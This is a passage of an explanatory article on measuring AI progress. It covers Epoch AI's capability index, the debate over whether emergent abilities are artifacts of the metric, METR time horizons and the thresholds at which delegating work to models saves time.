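| Benchmark difficulty | Model with capability 2 | Model with capability 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 95% | 7 points |
| 2 | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| 4 | 12% | 27% | 15 points |

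The second model is one unit more capable throughout, but its lead ranges from 7 to 23 points depending on the test. The middle benchmark also gives the strongest evidence of the difference. With 50 questions per test, the gap would be about 2.4 times its standard error on the middle benchmark and only 1.3 times on the easiest.

The slope also affects the scores. If the middle benchmark had a slope of 3, the more capable model would score 95% on it instead of 73%. With a slope of 0.5, the model would score 62%. A steep benchmark separates models sharply near its level of difficulty and saturates quickly, while a shallow one is useful over a wider range.

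Researchers can also use the formula to calculate capability from a score, which lets them compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose one model has taken only the easiest benchmark in the table and scored 88%, and another has taken only the hardest and scored 27%. If the difficulties are 0 and 4, the formula gives the first model a capability of 2 and the second a capability of 3, even though the second has a much lower raw score.

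The difficulties are estimated from models that were tested on more than one benchmark. If a model scores 88% on one benchmark and 50% on another, and both have a slope of 1, the second must be two units harder. A chain of such overlaps can connect an old, easy benchmark to a new one that no old model has been run on. A benchmark that shares no models with the others cannot be placed on the same scale.

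A computer estimates all the numbers at once. It starts every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Ho and colleagues say this usually takes a few seconds.

The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. So even if the formula fits the scores well, that doesn't establish what a unit on the scale means.

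### The data and the fit

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing. They left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use consistent set-ups. Others came from outside sources, which generally do not use the same software for every model, so the index's data also has the problem seen with ARC-AGI-3.

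The researchers tested how well one number per model describes all these results by comparing actual scores with those the formula gives. They used R², which is 1 if the formula reproduces every score exactly and 0 if it does no better than using the benchmark's average for every model. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. That is a good fit for such a simple formula, though these averages leave out the benchmarks with the least data. They also cover only scores the researchers already had, and matching known scores is easier than predicting new ones.

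The formula's largest errors differed by company. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and at least one did worse on the coding test. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the two companies emphasized different abilities. They say that capability cannot really be a single number, and that they treated it as one to find out whether the simplest version would be informative.

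They also checked whether the rankings seemed reasonable. GPT-5 had the highest capability in their list of well-known models, at 2.65, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 1.60 for the original GPT-4. This matches most users' impressions, but it is a weak test, because the researchers already knew which models people thought were better. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are less certain. Few models had done well on them, so most of the data came from the flat bottom of the curve, and the researchers think they probably overestimated how hard those benchmarks are.

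The main advantage of the index is that it covers a longer period than any single benchmark. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The trend was close to a straight line, even though the formula does not use models' release dates. When they allowed the line to bend once, the rate was 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterward.

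The bend suggests that progress accelerated, but the method also detected an acceleration, on average, in 38% of simulations that had none. In other simulations, where the speed of progress suddenly doubled, it usually detected the change within two or three months. The researchers recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

### How Epoch AI publishes the index

Epoch AI converts the raw numbers to a more convenient scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no maximum. To get an ECI, a model needs results on at least four benchmarks, and each benchmark must have scores between 0 and 1. The second requirement rules out leaderboards that rank models by how often people prefer one answer to another.

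Epoch AI re-estimates all the numbers whenever it adds results, so a model's ECI can change slightly even if nobody has tested that model again. This happens because new results can show that an old benchmark was easier or harder than it had seemed.

Some of the data come from AI companies, which may report only the benchmarks on which they do well. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running its own tests and by using independent leaderboards, where a company's bad results appear along with its good ones. It also warns that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks, which makes those models look more capable than they are. There is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more. If so, the index understates how far those models are behind the leading closed ones.

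Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general one. A model with a general ECI of 155 might have a mathematics ECI of 160, meaning that it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. The mathematics and software engineering indexes use some of the general ECI's benchmarks, while the cybersecurity index adds many that the general ECI leaves out.

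### What an average can hide

These separate indexes exist because a general score can hide important strengths and weaknesses. Epoch AI says that a highly specialized model may receive a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. A model with a high overall score can also fail at the specific task a user needs.

Suppose preparing an invoice involves reading an order, looking up prices, converting currencies and adding the total. One model succeeds at three of these steps 95% of the time but always gets the currency conversion wrong. Another succeeds at each step 70% of the time. The first has the higher average, 71% against 70%, but never produces a correct foreign invoice. The second gets all four steps right about 24% of the time if its errors are independent. No way of averaging the four scores would show that the first model needs only a currency converter to become very useful.

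People who favor aggregates can accept all this and still claim that an aggregate gives the fairer overall picture. A buyer can use an index to choose a few promising models before testing them on the job. They can also point out that a list of thresholds doesn't protect against a failure that nobody thought to test. But a buyer who knows that the job includes converting currencies will learn more from 50 questions on that step than from another 40 general benchmarks.

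## Why one model series can look sudden on a task and gradual on average

In the invoice example, the model that gets each of the four steps right 70% of the time gets all four right 24% of the time. If its successor gets each step right 95% of the time, it will get 81% of invoices right. Accuracy rises by 25 points on each step but by 57 points on whole invoices. All-or-nothing scoring can make gradual progress look sudden in this way. Averaging can have the opposite effect by smoothing out sudden progress, and both effects can occur in a single series of models.

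### All-or-nothing scoring

If an answer has *n* parts and a model gets each part right independently with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*ⁿ. With ten parts, the exact-match score is about 11% when *p* is 0.80, 35% at 0.90, 60% at 0.95 and 90% at 0.99. A partial-credit metric that counts correct parts would rise only from 80% to 99% over the same range.

Earlier progress barely changes the exact-match score. Raising *p* from 0.50 to 0.70 moves the score from 0.1% to 2.8%. The steep part begins at a higher *p* when answers are longer. To get half of all answers fully right, a model needs a *p* of 0.87 for five-part answers, 0.93 for ten-part answers, and 0.993 for hundred-part answers.

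Schaeffer and colleagues used this formula to explain how a smooth fall in loss could produce an apparent jump. Because loss is the negative logarithm of a token's probability, the chance of getting all *n* tokens right is e^(−*n* × loss). In the invented series below, the answer has ten tokens, and each model is larger than the one before and has half its loss.

| Model | Loss per token | Chance of getting a token right | Expected wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
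|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 8.0 | 0.00001% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 6 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

The number of wrong tokens falls most at the start, when exact match shows almost nothing.

Small tests make the flat part look even flatter. Model 3 would score exactly zero on about 40% of 50-question tests, and model 2 gets only one answer in 3,000 right. Large gaps between model sizes also make the rise look more sudden, as Edouard Harris argued in 2021. The largest of the four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could use had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

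Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent. A model that gets one digit of a sum wrong may well get others wrong too, which makes exact match higher than *p*ⁿ and the curve less steep. In the extreme case, where a model gets every part right or every part wrong, exact match equals *p*.

### Averaging over many tasks

Suppose there are 100 tasks, and the score on each climbs from 0 to 100 within half an order of magnitude of computing power, or roughly a threefold increase. If the climbs are spread evenly over four orders of magnitude, about 25 tasks climb in each order, and the average score rises about 25 points for every tenfold increase in computing power. On a graph with a logarithmic axis for computing power, the average is close to a straight line. But someone who needs only the 63rd task in this sequence will see no progress for about two and a half orders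 of magnitude, and then see the score go from 0 to 100 within a roughly threefold increase.

The average is smooth only if there are many tasks and they jump at different points. If the jumps fell at random over the four orders of magnitude, the average would rise by 25 points per order, typically give or take about 4 points with 100 tasks and about 14 with ten. If 80 of the 100 tasks depended on the same missing skill, such as answering in the required format, they would jump together and so would the average.

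In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) constructed an example in which averaging hides many jumps. They trained small networks on 500 versions of a puzzle. In each version, the network received 100 bits and had to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions was odd or even. The three positions differed from version to version, and some versions appeared far more often in training than others. Loss on each version stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for the more common versions, but the average loss fell smoothly.

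The smooth curve was a power law. Michaud and colleagues explain it by assuming that networks learn skills in order of how often they are useful, and that this frequency follows a power law. The loss that can still be removed after a network learns *n* skills is then proportional to *n*^(−α). With the exponent of 0.4 used in the puzzle, doubling the number of skills removes about 24% of that loss.

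The pattern is less clear in real language models. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven models from the open Pythia family on about 10 million tokens. The average loss followed a power law for the six smallest models but not for the largest. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. Averaging over sharp jumps therefore fully explains the smooth curve in the puzzle, but it may only partly explain the smooth average in language models.

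Smooth loss curves can also hide jumps during the training of a single model. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) grouped examples whose loss changed in similar ways. They found frequent breakthroughs in arithmetic and English that did not show in the overall loss.

A rise in a single ability can also look like a new kind of improvement, because scores on easier and harder tasks rise steeply at different times. In METR's time-horizon data, the fastest gains seem to have moved toward longer tasks over time. *CurveShift* (2026) compares this pattern with what would happen if a single ability kept rising. Scores on short tasks would approach 100% and stop improving, while longer tasks reached the steep part of their curves. This effect accounts for most of the apparent shift.

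### The 2022 claim of emergence

Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities as ones that nobody could predict by extrapolating from the results of smaller models. On a BIG-bench task of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, until the 13-billion-parameter model did clearly better. In Google's LaMDA family, the jump came at 68 billion parameters. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters for four- and five-digit sums. All-or-nothing scoring would make longer sums require larger models, since more digits must be correct, but longer sums are also harder in other ways.

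One surprising result came from Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters, without the major architectural changes that GPT-3's developers had suggested.

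However, the model size at which an ability appears can vary. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not. Wei and colleagues thought better training data might be one reason.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" anticipated the main objection to its claim that some abilities emerge suddenly as models grow. It warned that scoring long answers by exact match could make a series of small improvements look like emergence. But it considered this an incomplete explanation, because many of its examples were classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be right in every part.

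### Changing the metric

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that multiple-choice grading can also create jumps, because an answer is marked correct only once the right option becomes the most probable. They first tested their explanation on arithmetic, having GPT-3 models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers after seeing two worked examples. Under exact match, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly. When the researchers rescored the same answers by token edit distance, performance improved steadily with model size.

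They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model beat chance under exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as *p*ⁿ predicts. This is strong evidence about these two tasks, because the models' answers stayed the same and only the scoring changed. But a smoother edit-distance curve does not show that every gain was in arithmetic, because a model that learns only how many digits the answer should have will also get closer to the right answer.

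Schaeffer and colleagues then examined the abilities that Wei had marked by hand as emergent on BIG-bench. Over 92% of them appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-bench used those metrics. If BIG-bench used them for 80% of its tasks, 92% would be only a little higher than expected. Schaeffer and colleagues partly address this by noting that BIG-bench often scored one task with several metrics, and that most of those metrics showed no emergence at all.

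Rescoring the LaMDA models was a more direct test. On tasks where their abilities seemed to emerge under multiple-choice grading, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in vision models, where nobody had reported emergence. They trained networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved smoothly when scored on each character separately, but their scores jumped when they had to get several right to earn any credit. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but they don't establish that metrics created the jumps in language models.

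Chance may have produced other apparent jumps. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and results from about ten model families. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of combinations of these at around a million, though their figures multiply to about 90,000. With either number, a few combinations would probably look like jumps by luck.

In their May 2023 preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. They were more cautious in the version published later that year, writing that the choice was possibly responsible for some of the claimed cases and that others might be genuine.

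### Does a smooth metric remove the surprise?

Wei answered that some jumps remain even when answers get partial credit. He and his colleagues had rescored three BIG-bench tasks with metrics that reward similar wording, and performance still rose sharply at the same model size. But some of those metrics can themselves make scores rise sharply, which weakens this evidence. BLEU, a translation metric, checks for matching runs of one to four words and gives zero if any of those lengths has no match, so even a perfect three-word answer would get zero, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out.

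In Wei's other example, LaMDA models transliterated from the phonetic alphabet, and their loss had a large kink at about the model size where the ordinary score jumped. Loss has no pass mark that could cause such a kink, so this is better evidence of an abrupt change in the models. On a modified arithmetic task, by contrast, the loss was somewhat smoother than the exact-match score.

Loss can also improve without the model getting better at choosing the right answer. Wei and colleagues found that on three multiple-choice tasks, LaMDA's loss fell while its accuracy stayed near chance. The larger models gave less extreme probabilities, which raised the average log-probability of right and wrong options alike. At a certain size the two averages began to diverge, and accuracy rose.

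A model's loss and Brier score can improve even if its answers get no more accurate. For example, on questions with two options, one model might pick an option at random and give it a probability of 99%, while another gives each option 50%. Neither model's probabilities contain any information about the right answer. But the first model has an average loss of 2.31 and an average Brier score of 0.49, while the second has 0.69 and 0.25 (lower is better on both). A series of models that only became less overconfident would therefore improve smoothly on either measure. This could account for part of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found when they rescored LaMDA.

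The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that metrics create many of the sudden jumps in scores but doesn't think all emergence is a mirage. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on the blog Windows on Theory, he compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. As the athlete gradually jumps higher, the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. If the height of the jumps varies with a standard deviation of five centimeters, raising the average from 90 to 110 centimeters takes the success rate from 2% to 98%.

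Jump height obviously determines whether someone clears a hurdle, but people may not know how to break a complicated reasoning task into parts until someone has solved it. Barak therefore thinks that people may be unable to predict which new tasks a larger model will solve, even with a precise forecast of its loss.

In his earlier research on odd-or-even puzzles, the error dropped abruptly, but the network's weights on the relevant bits had been growing gradually. A researcher could find that smooth measure only by knowing which bits were relevant, which meant already knowing the solution. The jump still surprises someone who doesn't know the solution.

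### Jumps without a pass mark

Later experiments found abrupt changes even with continuous metrics, which have no pass mark. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. On certain tasks, performance rose above the level of guessing only once the loss fell below a threshold, whether or not the metric was continuous.

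Random differences between training runs may explain some of the jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers, using hundreds of random starting points. They trained the models on sums with at most 35 digits and tested them on sums with 40. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. The split remained when the researchers replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token in each answer.

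Suppose a model scores 90% if training succeeds and 0% if it fails, and the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average scores over many training runs are 9%, 27%, 45%, 63% and 81%. A developer who trains only one model of each size might get 0%, 0%, 90%, 90% and 90%. The jump is real for those models, but it might have come at a different size if the developer had trained them again.

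Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in an existing language model, Qwen2.5, with half a billion parameters. They made 80 copies, reset the last layer of each one differently, and trained them further on a mixture that was 10% MMLU questions. Some copies stayed near 0% because they never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the rest scored 25% or more. Guessing would score 25%, so the split mostly reflected whether a copy had learned the format, not how much it knew. Nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a leading model to see whether their scores split in the same way.

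Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for a cause of sudden gains. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, each size trained from ten random starting points. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct next number stayed very low for much of training, then shot up between two saved copies of the model. The timing varied between runs, but larger models learned the task earlier on average.

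The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words in the text. When the researchers copied the later attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version recovered most of the missing performance. This is good evidence of an abrupt internal change, but only for small models and simple tasks. Measuring probability can also make a change look more abrupt than it is, because probability is an S-shaped function of the internal scores a model gives to possible tokens. In a choice between two tokens, as one token's score rises steadily from 5 below the other's to 5 above it, its probability rises from under 1% to over 99%.

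### When the average itself jumps

An average over many questions can stay flat as models get larger and then jump. Wei and colleagues listed the average over MMLU's 57 subjects as an example of emergence. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 billion to 280 billion did much better. One likely reason is that all 57 tests use the same multiple-choice format, so a model that can't handle the format will do poorly on every subject, regardless of what it has learned.

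Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found another way a task score can jump suddenly. They tested 56 language models on six multiple-choice tasks that had shown emergence, and sorted the questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions got worse and then improved. Performance on easy questions improved, got worse, and then improved again. The two trends roughly canceled out until performance on easy questions began to improve again, at about the model size where the overall score jumped.

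The invented scores below show how this can happen when half the questions are easy and half are hard.

| Model, from smallest to largest | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 65 | 35 | 50 |
| 5 | 90 | 60 | 75 |

Scores on both groups of questions changed by ten points at each step between the first three models, but someone who saw only the average would conclude that nothing had changed.

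Wu and Lo suggest that models get worse on hard questions because they learn a tempting shortcut first. One MMLU question asks where heat *doesn't* flow under the second law of thermodynamics. The smaller models gave an average probability of 29% to the option that would be correct without the word "doesn't", and 18% to the correct one. For easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a known pattern in which a network's errors on new data fall, rise and fall again as the network grows.

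The scores used the probability each model gave to the correct option, so there was no pass mark. The average still rose sharply on MMLU and arithmetic, though it was smooth on a test of questions in Persian. A continuous metric therefore does not guarantee a smooth average.

There are reasons to be cautious about this explanation. Wu and Lo picked the start of each jump by eye and sorted questions by how well the models below that point had done. Some questions must have ended up in the hard group partly because those models happened to do badly on them, and larger models would probably do better on such questions anyway. Wu and Lo also say that some emergent tasks may not follow this pattern.

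### Choosing between the curves

A researcher can turn any steadily rising curve into a straight line by changing the vertical scale. For example, taking the tenth root of the exact-match scores in the ten-part example recovers the gradual rise in *p*. Raising a smooth score to the tenth power makes a gradual rise look sudden. Whether an ability appears suddenly therefore depends on how researchers measure it.

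Changing the scale can't reveal progress if the score doesn't change. If ten models of increasing size all score exactly at chance, their scores will still be equal after any transformation. A different measurement, such as the probability of the correct answer or the network's weights, may reveal progress, but there may not have been any.

A smooth average is therefore poor evidence that a particular job will become possible gradually. Nor does a jump on one task give much reason to think that models have suddenly improved in general. People can't tell from either curve which one they should care about. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and they knew of no study that had measured whether people's judgments of a model change gradually or jump at some threshold.

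## When a model becomes good enough for real work

In the earlier example of a 60-minute job that takes 15 minutes to check, a model was worth using once it succeeded more than 25% of the time. An employer who catches mistakes differently might need a much better model, or a worse one could be enough.

### How checking sets the threshold

Suppose the job still takes a person 60 minutes, but checking the model's work now takes 10 minutes and catches every mistake. If the person still redoes failed jobs from scratch, the threshold falls to 10/60, or about 17%.

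Now suppose mistakes go unnoticed, and each one eventually takes up 600 minutes of someone's time. Nobody spends time checking, so delegating takes an average of 600(1 − *p*) minutes, where *p* is the model's success rate. That is less than 60 minutes only if *p* is above 90%.

Most real checks catch some mistakes and miss others. If the ten-minute check catches a share *d* of them, the average time is 10 + (1 − *p*)(60*d* + 600(1 − *d*)) minutes.

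| Share of mistakes the check catches | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 17% |
| 95% | 43% |
| 80% | 70% |
| 50% | 85% |

A check that misses one mistake in 20 therefore more than doubles the success rate the model needs.

If the model gets good enough, it makes sense to stop checking its work. With a perfect ten-minute check, that point is a success rate of about 98%. Each extra percentage point saves 0.6 minutes per job below that rate and 6 minutes above it. Going from 98% to 100% therefore saves about as much time as going from 80% to 98%, although the gain from 80% to 98% would raise a benchmark average nine times as much. For work like this, there is a good case for using thresholds instead of averages.

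### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon is both an aggregate and a threshold. It combines results from many tasks to estimate the task length at which a model's predicted success rate falls to a chosen level. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, which takes four steps to calculate.

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks while METR times them. The original study used 170 tasks, mostly in software, which took people from one second to about 30 hours. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people take 30 and 120 minutes, the length is 60.
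2. The model attempts the same tasks, using software that gives it tools. A computer scores the attempts. Some tasks give partial scores, and for these the researchers choose a pass mark.
3. The researchers fit a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length.
4. They find the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve has the form *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which makes *b* about 0.86. Their estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, was a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. With that slope, the formula gives these lengths for other success rates:

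| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 99% | 14 seconds |
| 90% | 4 minutes |
| 80% | 10 minutes |
| 50% | 50 minutes |
| 17% | 5.4 hours |

In the delegation example, if a perfect check always takes a sixth as long as the job, this model is worth using on jobs of up to 5.4 hours. If nobody checks and a mistake costs ten times as much as the job, the limit is four minutes. The first and last rows of the table depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR's online guide, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that METR does not report a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

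At its 50% horizon, a model can succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Whether a second attempt is worthwhile depends on how the model's success rate varies between jobs. Suppose a model always succeeds on a third of jobs, never succeeds on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest. Its first attempt works 50% of the time, but a second attempt after a failure works only one time in six. If the job would take a person 60 minutes and checking the model's work takes 10, the second attempt saves no time on average. A user who can tell in advance which jobs suit the model will do much better than the average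 success rate suggests.

### What an eight-hour horizon leaves out

A model with an eight-hour horizon may not be able to do a day of an experienced employee's work. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who know their field but not the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried tasks from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

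METR's tasks, like most benchmark tasks, are less messy than ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both. METR later found that models performed substantially worse when the grading covered the overall quality of the work and not only what a program could test.

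METR counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times, not as one 1,000-hour task, because many people or models could divide the problems among themselves. METR's idea of a long task is more like fixing a complicated system, where each repair reveals another problem.

### METR's November 2026 update

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By early 2026, estimates for the best models had become very uncertain, including the estimate of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR corrected a statistical mistake that March, and Cotra (2026) gave a lower figure of about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used.

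On November 20, 2026, METR published new results that add much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for this length at the end of 2026 was 24 hours.

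In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. If the horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 167 hours in spring 2027. This calculation assumes that each doubling is as easy as the last, which may be wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

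Measuring such long tasks takes a lot of human time. If three people each attempted 20 tasks of 40 hours, they would spend 2,400 hours in total, nearly as much as the 2,529 hours of human attempts in the original study. Cotra notes that METR has few very long tasks and researchers have more often had to guess how long those tasks take people.

The other difficulty is that many important tasks have no answer a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes MIT Technology Review's account of two such tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

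METR also rated the evaluation designs on a graded scale. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The ratings show considerable progress that a count of useful designs would have missed, because the count would have stayed at zero. They also suggest that a design could clear METR's bar without being one its staff would want to use. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

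### Professional and freelance work

Two tests from 2025 are meant to measure how well models do work that people pay for. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or an engineering design. Other experts compared a model's result with a professional's, without knowing which was which.

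When OpenAI released the test in September 2025, the experts judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's on almost 48% of tasks. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December. These figures measure how often a model's work matches or beats an expert's, but a user's threshold could be higher or lower. A rough first draft may save time even if it is worse than the professional's, while a business may not tolerate even a small share of seriously wrong answers.

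OpenAI did a calculation much like the delegation example for its GDPval tasks. The tasks took professionals an average of 404 minutes, and reviewing a result took 109, so delegating saves time only if the model succeeds more than about 27% of the time. GPT-5 matched or beat the professional about 39% of the time. It produced answers in minutes, but if it had tried each task once and a person had redone the failures, it would have reduced the total time by only about 12%. GDPval also gives the model the files and instructions it needs, so it doesn't test whether a model can work out what a client wants.

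Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety set a stricter requirement in the Remote Labor Index, which they released in October 2025. They collected 240 completed freelance projects, including architectural plans, animations and video games. The projects had taken freelancers about 29 hours on average. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's version as finished work. The best agent at the time passed on 2.5% of projects.

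The researchers also ranked the agents by comparing their results directly. Newer agents ranked steadily higher than older ones, though a client would still have rejected nearly all their projects. The launch score is a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, which use much more capable models.

### Tests inside AI organizations

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a more recent test of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, an AI research organization. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its capability index. An aggregate score can therefore rank models sensibly without showing whether the best one is good enough for an employer.

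OpenAI published figures on its own researchers' work in November 2026. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. With a 25% success rate, agents would still save time on average if reliably checking their work took a sixth as long as doing it, but they would waste time if understanding and testing the code took a third as long as writing it.

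Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such internal data contradict the most optimistic charts. In Naam's comparison of the same models, the 80% horizons that people infer from benchmark scores are 33 times those from work inside OpenAI and 41 times those from work inside Google. Naam also compares two figures for the best models on September 1, 2026: a benchmark-based estimate of 26.7 hours and an OpenAI figure of about 12 minutes, which is 133 times smaller.

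Yet OpenAI had announced that same month that it had an automated "research intern." OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two descriptions can both be true, because the first requires 80% success on whatever employees assign, while the second covers well-defined tasks done under human supervision.

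Naam's comparison has other weaknesses. It converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons instead of measuring both kinds of work in the same way. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect how long its own staff would need, they will also look short beside METR's, since outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's maintainers.

Impossible tasks could matter just as much. People completed each of METR's original tasks at least once, but employees may ask for things that nobody could do as described. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the slope in METR's original data, this alone makes the 80% horizon five times shorter. Impossible tasks and the difference between insiders and outsiders could together account for a gap of the size Naam found, though nobody has shown that they do. Employers still have to deal with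 impossible requests, so the shorter horizon may be more useful for planning.

### Do programmers work faster?

METR tested the effect of AI on working speed more directly in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%.

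These developers knew their code very well, and METR's time horizons are least informative for such maintainers. They also had to read and correct what the models wrote. The study is strong evidence that people can misjudge whether a model has crossed their own threshold. We can infer little from it about other programmers or later models.

METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, found that developers from the first study who took part again were about 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. But many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. This probably excluded some of the tasks where AI helped most, so the real benefit may have been larger.

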